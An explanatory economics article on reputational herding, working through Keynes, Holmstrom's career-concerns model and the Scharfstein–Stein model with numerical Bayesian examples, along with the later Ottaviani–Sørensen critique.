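# Reputational herding: why managers copy their peers to share the blame

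## Why a manager might copy peers

Reputational herding means copying an earlier decision to protect one's reputation, regardless of what one's own information indicates. Economists have modelled it since 1990, mostly for company managers and financial professionals, whose ability others must judge from a few visible decisions and their results. The person who chooses safety tests at an AI developer is in a similar position.

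Suppose a manager at a manufacturing firm must decide whether to build a factory in a new market where a rival has just announced one. The manager's own survey of local buyers, which nobody else has seen, points to weak demand, so the factory would probably lose money. If the manager builds anyway and both factories fail, the rival will have made the same mistake. But if the manager stays out and the rival prospers, only the manager's firm will have been wrong, and its board will want to know who was responsible.

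The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." He argued that most professional investors try to guess what the market will pay for a share in a few months, and give little thought to what the business will earn over its life. In his account, long-term investors seem eccentric and rash to average opinion, and they attract the most criticism wherever committees, boards or banks manage the money. If they succeed, it only confirms the general belief that they are rash, and if they fail in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, they receive little mercy.

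Keynes had already made a similar observation about bankers in his essay *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931). Banks customarily kept a safety margin when lending against assets, typically 20 to 30 per cent for marketable ones. When the prices of many commodities and shares fell by 40 to 50 per cent, a great many banks lost their margins at the same time. Keynes complained that a "sound" banker fails to foresee and avoid danger but escapes blame because he goes under "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows".

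The 1931 passage is only about failure. The 1936 remark is a stronger claim, because it adds that a lone dissenter gets little credit for being right. Keynes offered no evidence for either beyond his experience of the City. In *Rational herding in financial economics*, a survey of the early models, Devenow and Welch (1996) name the 1936 remark as the motivation for two of them.

### How a result changes a reputation

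The survey of local buyers is a private signal, meaning information about the right decision that only one manager has. The evaluator is whoever judges the manager's ability from decisions and results, whether an employer, the labour market, a board, a court or the public. Economists here use "reputation" to mean the probability the evaluator currently assigns to the manager being able.

An evaluator revises that probability by Bayes' rule, which compares how often able and less able managers would produce the observed result. Suppose 50 of 100 managers are able. Able managers make the right call 80% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. After one decision each, 40 able managers and 25 less able ones have been right. An evaluator who knows only that a manager was right should put the chance that the manager is able at 40 out of 65, or 62%. Of the 35 who were wrong, only 10 are able,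 so a wrong call lowers a manager's reputation from 50% to 29%.

In general, let *r* be the reputation beforehand, *a* the chance that an able manager is right and *b* the chance that a less able one is. Then reputation becomes

- after a right call: *ra* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*]
- after a wrong call: *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)]

With these numbers, a wrong call lowers the manager's reputation by 21 points, while a right call raises it by only 12. Errors are rarer than successes, so each one reveals more about ability, and a manager who is right once and wrong once ends up at 39%, below the starting point. If *a* and *b* are equal, the result reveals nothing about ability and reputation doesn't change, as when a factory burns down in an earthquake.

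In the new-market example, suppose the survey leaves a 60% chance that staying out is right. Everyone will eventually see from the rival's factory which choice was correct, so the evaluator can mark the manager right or wrong whether the manager builds or stays out. If the evaluator marks each decision in isolation, staying out gives an expected reputation of 48.4% (a 60% chance of rising to 62% and a 40% chance of falling to 29%), while building gives 41.8%. Even a manager who cares only about reputation will therefore follow the survey, as the firm would want.

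Copying becomes attractive when the evaluator reacts less strongly to results that the manager shares with a rival. If a shared failure lowers the manager's reputation only to 45%, and a shared success raises it only to 55%, building alongside the rival gives an expected reputation of 49%. This is slightly better than staying out, even though the manager believes that building is the wrong decision. The sharing-the-blame effect is the part of this motive that comes from the lighter penalty for a joint error. The 45% and 55% are arbitrary, and a theory has to explain why a sensible evaluator would treat shared results differently. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives the best-known explanation, in which managers mimic one another and ignore substantive private information.

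### Career concerns

Managers care about their reputation because their future pay and jobs depend on it. Economists call the resulting wish to look able *career concerns*. The standard model comes from *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999), which Bengt Holmstrom wrote in 1982. It challenges the economist Eugene Fama's suggestion that the labour market disciplines managers without any need for bonuses or detailed contracts, since a manager who slacks will earn less later.

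In the model, each period's output is the sum of the manager's talent, the manager's effort and luck. Employers see only the total. They pay a wage in advance, equal to the output they expect based on past results. Extra effort today therefore raises tomorrow's wage, because employers attribute part of the higher output to talent. Employers know this and subtract the effort they expect, so they are not fooled. Holmstrom compares the situation to a rat race, because managers must still put in that effort to avoid looking less talented than they are.

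The pull is strongest early in a career. If employers are as uncertain about a new manager's talent as they are about the effect of luck on one year's output, the first year's result gets a weight of one half in their revised estimate, and the ninth year's result gets one tenth. Once employers know the manager's talent almost exactly, another result can hardly change their estimate. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the original paper and found that the results remain qualitatively the same.

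Career concerns make people work, but the second part of Holmstrom's paper shows that they can also distort investment. Much of a manager's talent lies in picking good projects, so every project is also a test of the manager. In the example above, a 65% chance of reaching 62% and a 35% chance of dropping to 29% average out to 50%, the reputation the manager started with. If pay rises in proportion to reputation, the test makes a manager's pay less certain without raising it on average. A manager who dislikes risk would therefore rather report that no worthwhile project turned up, and the firm cannot prove otherwise. The firm cares about a project's profits and losses, but the manager prefers projects that can fail for outside reasons, because their outcomes reveal less about the manager's talent.

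The problem is worse when only the manager knows the odds. In Holmstrom's last example, a talented manager's project succeeds with probability *s*, which the manager sees and the firm does not, while an untalented manager's project has a 50% chance of success. Every value of *s* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, gains and losses are the same size, and the firm wants the manager to invest whenever *s* is above one half. Suppose the evaluator assumes that managers do so. The average *s* among those who invest is then three quarters, and starting from 50%, a success raises reputation to 60% while a failure lowers it to 33%. A manager whose *s* is barely above one half can expect to end up at about 47% by investing, but stays at 50% by doing nothing. Only managers with *s* above three quarters gain by investing. Once the evaluator realizes this, the average *s* assumed for investors rises to seven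 eighths, failure damages reputation more, and the threshold rises again. The only stable outcome is that nobody invests, even though the manager is indifferent to risk.

Holmstrom did not think real firms avoided risk this completely. If pay rises faster than perceived talent, or if managers know that the market undervalues them, some will take risks to prove themselves. The manager in his model also has no peers, so doing nothing is safe because no one learns how a rejected project would have turned out. If a rival builds the factory that a manager rejected, everyone can see the result. A manager who stays out can then be wrong in public, while one who joins in has an outside reason to offer if the project fails. The same caution that made Holmstrom's manager do nothing can therefore lead a manager with peers to imitate them.

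### Four reasons for copying

Two managers who build factories in the same new market may not have copied each other. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) counts a decision as herding only if the investor would have chosen differently without knowing what others had done. When interest rates jump and many investors sell shares, they are reacting to the same news, which the paper calls "spurious" herding. Even when one manager has copied another, there are at least four possible reasons, and an observer who sees only the factory can't tell which one applies.

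The manager may copy because the rival's decision to build is evidence of what its survey found, and that survey may be better than the manager's own. This is informational herding. Its extreme case is the information cascade, in which everyone from some point on ignores their own signal because earlier choices outweigh it. In the simplest model, this happens as soon as the people who have invested outnumber those who have declined by two. Later decisions then add no information, so a mistaken cascade can continue. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that if each private signal is right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong 43.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45% error rate of someone deciding alone. People in a cascade still believe they are making the better choice and would make it with their own money and nobody watching, whereas a manager protecting a reputation may copy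 a decision while believing it to be wrong.

Sometimes people benefit directly from doing what others do. Devenow and Welch give the examples of driving on the same side of the road as everybody else and of bank runs, where the last depositors to withdraw may find nothing left. Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice, so each entrant tries to match the expected taste of the others. Companies may copy each other defensively. In *Why do firms imitate each other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) discuss information-based theories and a second group in which firms match a rival's move to keep competitive parity or to soften the rivalry between them. Our manager might build simply to stop the other firm from having the market to itself.

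Law or customers may also force the choice. A regulator can require every firm in a trade to install the same equipment, and a large buyer can refuse suppliers who lack a particular certificate. Sociologists describe a looser form of this pressure. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, describes neo-institutional theory as holding that organisations imitate one another to conform to expectations about legitimate behaviour. This motive can overlap with the reputational one, because a court or a customer may be judging the manager as well as the firm. The reputational motive differs in that it concerns someone's belief about one person's ability rather than the organisation's acceptance.

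Finally, a manager might copy peers to protect their own reputation. Barber, Heath and Odean, in *Reason based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market*, recall the information systems managers who bought expensive IBM computers when cheaper competing machines were probably just as good. The purchase was easy to justify if anything went wrong, hence the saying that no one ever got fired for buying IBM. The example illustrates the motive well but is rather weak evidence for it, because a buyer might also have taken IBM's popularity as a sign of quality, wanted machines that worked with those of other firms, or had customers who insisted on IBM.

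In principle, one could separate the motives by changing the circumstances. If a manager saw the rival's survey and it proved worthless, one who copied only to learn would stop, while one who wanted protection from blame would continue, at least until the evaluator also read the survey. If the decision were anonymous, so that no result could ever be linked to the manager, the reputational motive would disappear, but a legal requirement or the gain from matching a rival would remain.

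Researchers can seldom tell the causes of herding apart outside a laboratory. Trading records do not show motives, and Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that anyone can do so without better data on what participants expected. Devenow and Welch describe a case among New England banks, taken from work by the economist Raghuram Rajan. For many quarters, the banks did not raise their reserves against bad loans, although losses were mounting. Then one bank did, and almost all the others followed at once. Rajan attributes this to reputation, because a less able banker can admit losses without standing out when enough other banks admit them too. Devenow and Welch also list bank write-downs among the events that cascades might explain, since the other banks could have learned something about local borrowers from the first bank's announcement. The timing fits both explanations, and choosing between them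 would require knowing what the other bankers believed about their own loans just before the announcement.

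## The Scharfstein–Stein model, step by step

Scharfstein and Stein derive the lighter penalty for a shared error from an assumption about managers' information. Able managers look at the same facts, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, and when those facts are misleading they all make the same mistake. Less able managers are in effect guessing, independently of one another. An evaluator who knows this will treat agreement between two managers as evidence that both are able, even when both turn out to be wrong.

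### The set-up

Two managers, A and B, each decide whether to invest in the same project. A goes first. B sees A's decision but not the information behind it, and then decides. Later everyone learns whether the project was good or bad, even if neither manager invested. The evaluator, here the labour market, then revises its opinion of both managers, which is all the managers care about. A good project makes a profit for the firm that invests, a bad one makes a loss, and staying out earns nothing.

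The project is good with probability α. Each manager is able with probability θ, and neither the managers nor the evaluator know who is able. (The original paper calls the two types "smart" and "dumb".) Before deciding, each manager gets a private signal, which is either good or bad:

- An able manager sees a good signal with probability *p* if the project is good, and with a lower probability *q* if it is bad.
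- A less able manager sees a good signal with probability *z* in both cases, so the signal is pure noise.
- Two able managers see the same signal. In every other case the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that they are related only through the true quality of the project.

One further assumption fixes the value of *z*:

*z* = α*p* + (1 − α)*q*

The right-hand side is how often an able manager sees a good signal, averaged over good and bad projects. The equation therefore means that able and less able managers see good signals equally often, so managers learn nothing about their own ability from their signals.

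Without this assumption, managers might want to hide a bad signal for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose that half of all managers are able and half of all projects are good, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, but that able managers see good signals 50% of the time and less able managers only 30%. A good signal then also suggests that the manager is able. If the evaluator assumed that managers always follow their signals, a manager with a bad signal could expect a reputation of 42% by staying out and 52% by investing. Even a manager with nobody to copy would therefore invest regardless of the signal.

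### Why A follows the signal

In *Reputational Herding*, a set of slides for a London School of Economics reading group, Moreno de Barreda (2011) derives the result for the symmetric case, where *q* = 1 − *p* and α = *z* = 1/2. The numbers below use that case with θ = 1/2 and *p* = 0.8. The assumption about *z* holds, since half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2 is 0.5.

A separating equilibrium is a stable pattern of play in which managers with different signals act differently, so their actions reveal their signals. One exists for A if A would want to invest after a good signal and stay out after a bad one when the evaluator expects A to do so.

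A sees a good signal 65% of the time when the project is good (80% if able, 50% if not) and 35% of the time when it is bad. Good and bad projects are equally common, so after a good signal A believes that the project is good with probability 65%. As with the lone manager in the earlier example, the evaluator will put A's reputation at 62% after a correct decision and at 29% after a wrong one. If A invests, A's expected reputation is 0.65 × 62% + 0.35 × 29%, which is 50%. If A stays out, A will be right only 35% of the time, and the expected reputation falls to 40%. The calculation is reversed for a bad signal, so A follows the signal in both cases.

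A's expected reputation after following the signal is θ, the reputation A started with, for any values that satisfy the assumption about *z*. The signal itself contains no information about A's ability, and an evaluator who interprets A's behaviour correctly doesn't raise or lower their estimate of that ability on average. If A goes against the signal, A's expected reputation is lower, because the evaluator infers that A received the opposite signal, which is more likely to be wrong.

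### Why nobody can expect B to do the same

Suppose A stays out. B and the evaluator both conclude that A's signal was bad, but B's own signal is good. The two signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and B thinks the project is as likely to be good as bad.

We also assume that the evaluator infers B's signal from B's action, as it did with A. In a hypothetical set of 1,600 pairs of managers, half the pairs face a good project and half a bad one, and the four combinations of ability are equally common. A has a bad signal in 800 of the pairs, and the table sorts these by what happens to B when B follows B's own signal.

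| Who is able | B right alone | B wrong alone | B right with A | B wrong with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| Only A | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Only B | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All pairs | 150 | 150 | 370 | 130 |
| Share in which B is able | 53% | 13% | 65% | 46% |

B is right alone when the project is good, A's signal is bad and B's is good. In 200 pairs, the project is good and only B is able. A's signal is a guess, so it is bad in half of these pairs, and B's signal is good in 80% of that half, which gives 80 pairs. Two able managers never disagree, so the first row has zeros for both results in which only one manager is right. Altogether, B is right alone in 150 pairs and able in 80 of them, or 53%.

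The bottom row shows what the evaluator will think of B in each case. B thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad, so investing gives an expected reputation halfway between 53% and 13%, or 33%. Staying out gives the average of 65% and 46%, or 56%. B would therefore stay out even with a good signal. This contradicts the evaluator's assumption that B would invest in that case, so no separating equilibrium exists for B.

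A quicker way to get the 33% is to note that disagreement rules out the possibility that both managers are able. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and B is able in only one of them. More generally, openly disagreeing lowers B's expected reputation from θ to θ/(1 + θ), even before anyone knows how the project turned out.

B's reputation is 33 points higher after a shared error than after a lone one (46% against 13%), but only 12 points higher after a shared success than after a lone one (65% against 53%). About three quarters of the advantage of copying therefore comes from the milder treatment of joint mistakes, the sharing-the-blame effect. An able manager who errs has usually seen the same misleading signal as other able managers, so B could well be able and still make an error that A also made. But if A was right and B was wrong, B can't have seen the signal that an able A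 would have seen.

Keynes's remark about failing conventionally is not quite true in this example, since a lone success (53%) still does more for B's reputation than a shared failure (46%). It becomes true when able managers are less reliable. If *p* falls to 0.7 and *q* rises to 0.3, a lone success leaves B at 47% and a shared failure at 53%, so the evaluator thinks better of B for being wrong with the other manager than for being right alone. The two outcomes are equally good for B at *p* = 0.75. Bikhchandani and Sharma say that a joint error raises the employer's opinion of the second manager, which is correct only when *p* is below that value.

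### What the signals must have in common

If able managers' signals were conditionally independent, A's decision would not affect how the evaluator interprets B's result. B would get 62% for being right and 29% for being wrong, whether or not A had made the same choice. With the project equally likely to be good or bad, B would expect 45% from either choice and, being indifferent, might as well follow the signal. Scharfstein and Stein therefore wrote that herd behaviour "requires smart managers' prediction errors to be at least partially correlated". However, in a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that reputational herding often occurs without such correlation once the assumption about *z* is dropped.

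Partial correlation is enough to make copying the better choice. If two able managers saw the same signal half the time and independent signals otherwise, B could expect 40% from speaking up and 51% from copying. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which tests a later model on stock analysts, also predicts more copying when experts' information is highly correlated.

The model also depends on less able managers making unrelated mistakes, which is open to doubt. Weak managers may all read the same newsletter or hire the same consultant. Suppose two less able managers always saw the same worthless signal and nothing else changed. Open disagreement would then rule out the case where both are able and the case where both are less able. B could expect 50% by speaking up and 45% by copying, so the incentive to copy would disappear. As Ottaviani and Sørensen describe the original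 argument, better managers' signals must be *more* correlated than those of worse managers. An evaluator has to believe that good managers are especially likely to make the same mistakes as each other, not just that managers in a trade tend to.

This is plausible in some trades. Competent engineers who test a bridge design with the same standard methods should get the same answer, and an unknown flaw in the steel would make them all wrong. It is less plausible where success depends on noticing something others have missed, because the able managers are the ones who disagree.

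### The equilibrium in which B copies

The evaluator can't assume that B's action reflects B's signal, so the remaining equilibrium is a pooling equilibrium, a stable pattern of play in which managers act alike whatever their signals. A follows A's own signal, and B copies A.

The evaluator knows that B would have copied A whichever signal B saw, so B's decision is no evidence of that signal. B's reputation therefore stays at 50% whether the project turns out well or badly. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog" around the manager's ability. The 65% and 46% in the table never occur, because they apply only if the evaluator still believes that B is acting independently. B doesn't break away because a lone error would lower B's reputation to 13%.

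Bikhchandani and Sharma add that B's imitation also protects A's reputation, but this seems possible only if the evaluator doesn't realize that B is copying. If A invests and the project fails, an evaluator who does realize it won't count B's investment in A's favour, since B would have invested anyway. A's reputation falls to 29%, just as it would if B did not exist.

For the equilibrium to hold, B must also expect to lose by departing from it. That depends on what the evaluator would infer if B invested after A had stayed out. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this belief, because B never does that in the equilibrium, so the theorist has to assume one. The natural assumption is that B had a good signal. B's expected reputation from investing would then be 33% with a good signal and 24% with a bad one. Copying A gives 50%, so B stays out in either case.

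The result depends on what the evaluator infers from B's departure. If the evaluator inferred nothing, B's reputation would stay at 50% and B would be indifferent. If the evaluator inferred a *bad* signal, a B with a good signal could expect a reputation of 56%, and the equilibrium would collapse. But it would be strange to infer a bad signal from a decision to invest. It is more natural to infer a good one, also because a manager with a good signal has less to lose by investing than one with a bad signal.

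Pooling equilibria are easy to find in models like this one, so their existence alone proves little. Moreno de Barreda points out that investing is "pure cheap talk" for the manager, who bears none of the profit or loss. If everyone expects B's action to be uninformative, B has no reason to make it informative. There is even an equilibrium in which B always does the opposite of A. Valsecchi's (2008) survey *Learning from Experts* describes the same problem in a related model by Crawford and Sobel, where a listener who expects meaningless messages will always get them.

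The stronger result is that no equilibrium is more informative than pooling. Suppose B sometimes invested after a good signal and sometimes copied A. Investing would still reveal the good signal and bring an expected 33%, while copying would bring at least 50%, so B would stop investing altogether.

### What copying costs

Suppose a good project earns 1.2 and a bad one loses 1. The firm wants A to invest only after a good signal, because the project earns 0.43 on average after a good signal and loses 0.23 after a bad one. If A stays out and B has a good signal, the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and investing would earn half of 1.2 minus half of 1, or 0.1 on average. B stays out anyway, so the firm forgoes this gain.

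This happens in nearly 19% of all pairs. When both signals are bad, B should stay out anyway. When A has invested and B's signal is bad, the project is again worth 0.1 on average, so B is right to follow A. Averaged over all cases, copying reduces the value of B's project from 0.234 to 0.215, about 8%. If the figures were reversed, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.2, copying would instead be wasteful because B would sometimes follow A into a project that loses 0.1 on average.

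The 8% loss is small partly because B's signal was only about as good as A's. The loss grows with more managers. A third manager learns nothing from B's decision, so he is in the same position B was, and so is every later manager. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that everyone imitates the first manager, no matter how many of the others hold contrary signals.

The whole herd is then right only when A is right, which is 65% of the time. If someone could read all hundred signals, the fifty or so able managers would agree with one another, and the other managers' guesses would roughly cancel out. The majority would almost always match the able managers' signal, which is right 80% of the time. It could not do better, because the able managers all see the same signal and can all be wrong together. Bikhchandani and Sharma are therefore a little optimistic when they write that good signals will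 eventually predominate if the investment is profitable, because with these numbers that fails to happen for one good project in five.

The manager's indifference to profit is an extreme assumption. Suppose the amounts are in millions of dollars and B gets 5% of the firm's gains and losses. Speaking up is then worth an expected $100,000 to the firm and $5,000 to B. When the evaluator takes B's action at face value, B will follow the signal only if B values that $5,000 more than 22 points of reputation, the difference between 56% and 33%. Someone with a long career ahead probably would not. If the project were a hundred times larger, B's expected share would be $500,000, which might be enough.

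### Firms, markets and meetings

Scharfstein and Stein apply the model to corporate investment, the stock market and decision-making within firms. Its assumptions fit some of these settings better than others.

Corporate investment, as in the two-factory example, fits the model most closely. But the model assumes that everyone learns the project's quality even when nobody invests. In practice, if A and B both stay out, there may be no factory to learn from. B would then run no risk of exposure, like Holmstrom's manager without peers, and so would be even less willing to invest alone.

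Share prices complicate the second application. In the model, B can invest on the same terms as A, but a share usually becomes cheaper when informed investors decline to buy it. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 1 more or 1 less than its starting price, with equal probability. When A refuses to buy, traders infer that A received a bad signal, and the price falls by 0.3. B's good signal cancels A's bad one, so B knows that the share is worth its starting price on average and could buy it for 0.3 less.

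Without a reputation to protect, B would buy. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that such price adjustments prevent information cascades in simple markets, because each investor's private signal tips the decision. They consider it unclear how much price changes reduce the inefficiency when investors herd to protect their reputations. In the strict version of the model, prices should not change B's behaviour, because the evaluator compares B's signal with the share's true value and B does not gain from the discount. If B copied, B's clients would forgo 0.3, whereas at a fixed price they would forgo nothing. A fund manager whose pay depends partly on returns would have a reason to buy, which would grow stronger as the share became cheaper.

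Within a firm, A and B might be two executives who take turns giving their views on a proposal at a meeting, with the chief executive as the evaluator. Once A has spoken against it, B has the same reasons as before to agree, so the chief executive hears two opinions but learns only what A knew.

This problem would disappear if B had to write down a recommendation before hearing A's. B would not know which view to copy, and B's best guess would be that A had seen the same signal, which happens 62.5% of the time. If B saw a good signal and reported it honestly, B's expected reputation would be 50%. It would fall to 36% if B reported a bad signal instead, because B would usually disagree with A and would often be wrong as well. Both executives would therefore report what they had seen, and the chief executive could combine the two signals.

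Simultaneous reports are not always better. Valsecchi describes a 1993 model by Austen-Smith in which the decision-maker learns more when two experts report one after the other. Unlike A and B, those experts have a stake in the decision and try to steer it their own way. A chief executive who wants honest advice would need to know whether the advisers worry more about the proposal's outcome or about their own reputations.

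## When herding needs shared blame and when it does not

Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment, published ten years after the model, shows that reputational herding requires correlated errors only if the project has one particular prior probability of being good. With almost any other prior, B will sometimes copy A even if their signals are conditionally independent and the evaluator treats shared and lone errors alike.

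### A special starting belief

The 1990 claim depends on the assumption that *z* = α*p* + (1 − α)*q*. For given values of *p*, *q* and *z*, only one value of α satisfies it. If *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2 and *z* = 0.5, then α must be exactly 0.5, which means good and bad projects are equally common.

In the 1990 model, the assumption guarantees that A follows A's own signal, but according to the comment, A would usually do so anyway. A's reputation is again 62% after a correct decision and 29% after a wrong one, so A picks whichever choice is more likely to be right. Signals are right 65% of the time, so if α is between 35% and 65%, A invests after a good signal and stays out after a bad one.

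Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, give the general form of this range and show that outside it a manager's decision reveals nothing. If α is 70%, for example, A still thinks the project has a 56% chance of being good after seeing a bad signal. A would rather people think the signal was good, so A invests anyway. Even with no peer to copy, a manager who wants to look well informed is drawn towards what people already believe.

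Because A's decision is informative, B starts from α updated for that decision, rather than from α itself. If α is 50%, B's starting belief is 65% when A has invested and 35% when A has stayed out. So if the assumption about *z* holds for the first manager, it must fail for the second.

These two figures are also the limits of the range in which a manager follows a signal, which is why B was indifferent in the earlier example with independent signals. If α rises to just 51%, A's investment takes B's starting belief to 66%, and B strictly prefers to copy.

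### An example with independent signals

Suppose that 60% of projects are good and nothing else changes. A still follows A's own signal, since 60% is within the range. If A invests, B puts the probability of a good project at 74%. If B then sees a bad signal, it cancels A's good one and brings the probability back to 60%.

Suppose the evaluator expects B to follow B's own signal. The signals are independent, so the evaluator judges B only on whether B was right:

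- If B invests, the expected reputation is 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 29%, or 48%.
- If B stays out, it is 0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 29%, or 42%.

B therefore invests with either signal. The evaluator, knowing this, learns nothing from B's decision and leaves B's reputation at 50%.

Whether B's copying harms the firm depends on the amounts at stake. If a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1, a project with a 60% chance of success is worth 0.2 on average, and the firm benefits from B's copying. If a bad project loses 2, the same project is worth −0.2. A was right to invest, because A's good signal alone made the project worth 0.21, but B also knew of a bad signal and should have stayed out. A invests and B sees a bad signal in about 23% of cases.

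The same figures lead to the opposite mistake when A stays out. B's starting belief is then 45%, which is within the range, so B can credibly follow a signal. A good signal raises the probability of success to 60%, and B invests in a project that loses 0.2 on average, so the firm would have been better off if B had copied A and stayed out. The mistake arises because investing helps B's reputation whenever the probability is above one half, but the firm needs at least two thirds to break even.

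Other firms may benefit from this second mistake. An owner investing their own money would stay out after A did, whatever their signal, so a third investor would learn nothing from that decision. But B's decision reveals B's signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that managers' concern for reputation can sometimes improve the flow of information in this way.

### Longer sequences and weaker signals

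Even if α is exactly 50%, independent signals prevent herding only for the second manager. Suppose that B, being indifferent, follows B's own signal and that both A and B invest. A third manager, C, starts from a probability of 78%, and a bad signal lowers it only to 65%. C invests anyway, and so does everyone after C.

If A and B disagree, their signals cancel out and C is in the position A was in. Two successive managers agree 54.5% of the time, so there is a 98% chance that a herd has formed after ten managers have decided. According to the comment, a long enough sequence of managers with independent signals always ends in a reputational herd, whatever the starting belief.

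The comment also gives a counterexample to the 1990 claim in which the two managers satisfy the assumption on *z* and B still copies A. The example adds a third, neutral signal that carries no information and that able and less able managers see equally often. Suppose this signal makes up 20% of all signals and A decides by coin toss after seeing it. Good and bad projects are again equally common.

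A's investment is now slightly weaker evidence than a good signal, because it may have come from the coin. It raises the probability of a good project to 62%, which falls to 47% if B's own signal is bad. If gains and losses are equal, B should invest after a good or neutral signal and stay out after a bad one.

However, if the evaluator expected that, a B with a bad signal would do better by investing, with an expected reputation of 47.2% against 46.1% for staying out. Staying out would reveal B's bad signal, and B's reputation would fall to 29% if the project succeeded. An investment might have followed a neutral signal, which is no sign of poor ability, so B's reputation would fall only to 38% if the project failed. This smaller drop does not depend on A having made the same mistake. B therefore ends up investing whatever the signal.

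### Two channels

A's decision can affect B in two ways. It changes what B believes about the project, which the comment calls the probability channel. It can also change how the evaluator judges B's result, which is the payoff channel. The sharing-the-blame effect works through the payoff channel.

The worked examples show each reason for copying separately. When α was 50% and able managers saw the same signal, B copied only because the evaluator judged shared results more kindly. B also copied when α was 60% and signals were independent, but only because investing was more likely to be right.

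The table combines the two. It gives B's expected gain in reputation, in percentage points, from copying A's decision instead of following a signal that contradicts it. As before, the evaluator takes B's decision at face value.

| Signals of able managers | α = 50% | α = 60%, A invests | α = 60%, A stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| Identical | 22 | 28 | 16 |

With these numbers, shared blame has a much stronger effect than the probability channel, and it makes B copy in both directions even when the probability channel favours following the signal.

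The probability channel closely resembles informational herding. If signals are independent and gains and losses are equal, a manager who cares only about reputation will make the same choices as an owner who cares only about profit. Their motives still differ, so in the example with a loss of 2, the owner needs better odds before investing, while the manager still chooses whatever is more likely to be right.

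### Where only shared blame can cause herding

Isolating the payoff channel requires cases where A's decision can't change B's beliefs about anything that matters. The comment describes three, including one in which managers have some private knowledge of their own ability, but not too much.

Herding could in theory also occur between unrelated projects. Suppose manager A is deciding on a factory in Brazil and manager B on a payroll system. B learns nothing about payroll systems from A's decision, so if their signals are independent, B has no reason to imitate it. But if able managers tended to get good signals at the same time, an evaluator would take agreement between A and B as a sign of ability, and B would have a reason to approve the payroll system because A had approved the factory. Ottaviani and Sørensen don't find this very plausible, since it is unclear why signals about unrelated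 matters should be correlated. If both projects depended on interest rates, for example, the correlation would make sense, but the projects would no longer be unrelated.

So far, every signal has been weak enough for other people's decisions to outweigh it. In the remaining case, which is more realistic, a manager sometimes finds proof. For example, an engineer may discover that the ground under a proposed factory can't support it, which would remain true however many rivals were optimistic.

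In the comment's example, some signals prove whether the project is good or bad, and the rest are only hints. Suppose able managers find proof 30% of the time and less able ones 20%. Half of the managers are able, and half of the projects are good. Manager A has invested, and manager B then finds proof that the project will fail.

If signals are independent, B expects a reputation of 60% from staying out and 47% from investing, so B stays out. Managers who have only hints may keep copying one another, but the crowd eventually gets it right, because anyone who finds proof of failure will break away and everyone afterwards will know the project is bad. If nobody breaks away for a long time, the project is probably good.

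The result is different if two able managers always see the same signal. An able A would have found the same proof as an able B, so if B stays out, the evaluator can tell that they aren't both able. B now expects 44% by staying out and 51% by investing, so B invests in a project that B knows will fail. Only shared blame can produce this result, because nothing A does could make B think the project is good.

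B would stay out if finding proof were a clearer sign of ability. If able managers found proof 60% of the time and less able ones still found it 20% of the time, staying out would bring B 67% and investing 43%. According to the comment, herding is more likely in this example when A has a better reputation.

### Scharfstein and Stein's reply

Scharfstein and Stein's reply, published alongside the comment in 2000, uses a strong definition of herding, in which the second manager "always ignores his own information and follows" the first. The example with independent signals and α = 60% doesn't meet this definition, because B copies A when A invests but not when A refuses to.

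On this definition, the original claim holds up well in the two-signal model. If signals are independent and the managers have equal reputations, B copies an investment only if α is above 50% and a refusal only if α is below 50%, so B can't strictly prefer to copy both. Correlation makes B copy both, and the comment acknowledges that correlation produces a stronger form of herding in this model.

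But the claim still depends on details of the model, such as the managers having equal reputations. If A's reputation is 70% and B's is 50%, A's signal is right 71% of the time. With α at 50%, A's decision moves the probability of a good project to 71% or 29%, and B's signal is too weak to outweigh it. B then always follows A, even though the signals are independent and the assumption about *z* holds for A.

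The two-signal structure is another such detail. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, consider signals that vary continuously in strength, from almost worthless to fairly informative. In their example, two experts of equal reputation report one after the other on a question with two equally likely answers. The first expert can credibly communicate only which answer the signal favours, not how strongly. This report raises the probability of that answer from 50% to 62.5%. The second expert could report informatively only if the probability were between about 49.3% and 50.7%, and so repeats the first expert's answer whatever their own signal. This is herding under the strong definition, and it occurs even though the signals are conditionally independent.

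The range is so narrow because some of the second expert's possible signals are very weak. Once opinion favors one side, an expert with a weak contrary signal will agree with it. Anyone who still dissents must have had a strong contrary signal, so being wrong looks worse for them, and experts with slightly stronger signals also stop dissenting. This continues until nobody dissents, much as the threshold for investing kept rising in Holmstrom's example.

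Neither side of the exchange disputes the sharing-the-blame effect, in which correlated errors encourage copying. But the exchange shows that reputational herding, even in the strong sense used in the reply, doesn't generally require shared blame.

### What a herd can reveal about its cause

Suppose ten fund managers buy the same share, its price collapses, and we learn from interviews that all ten were worried about their jobs. This would be good evidence that reputation mattered to them, but it wouldn't show that they expected to share the blame. Each may have expected to be judged alone and bought the share because the earlier purchases made it look like the safest choice.

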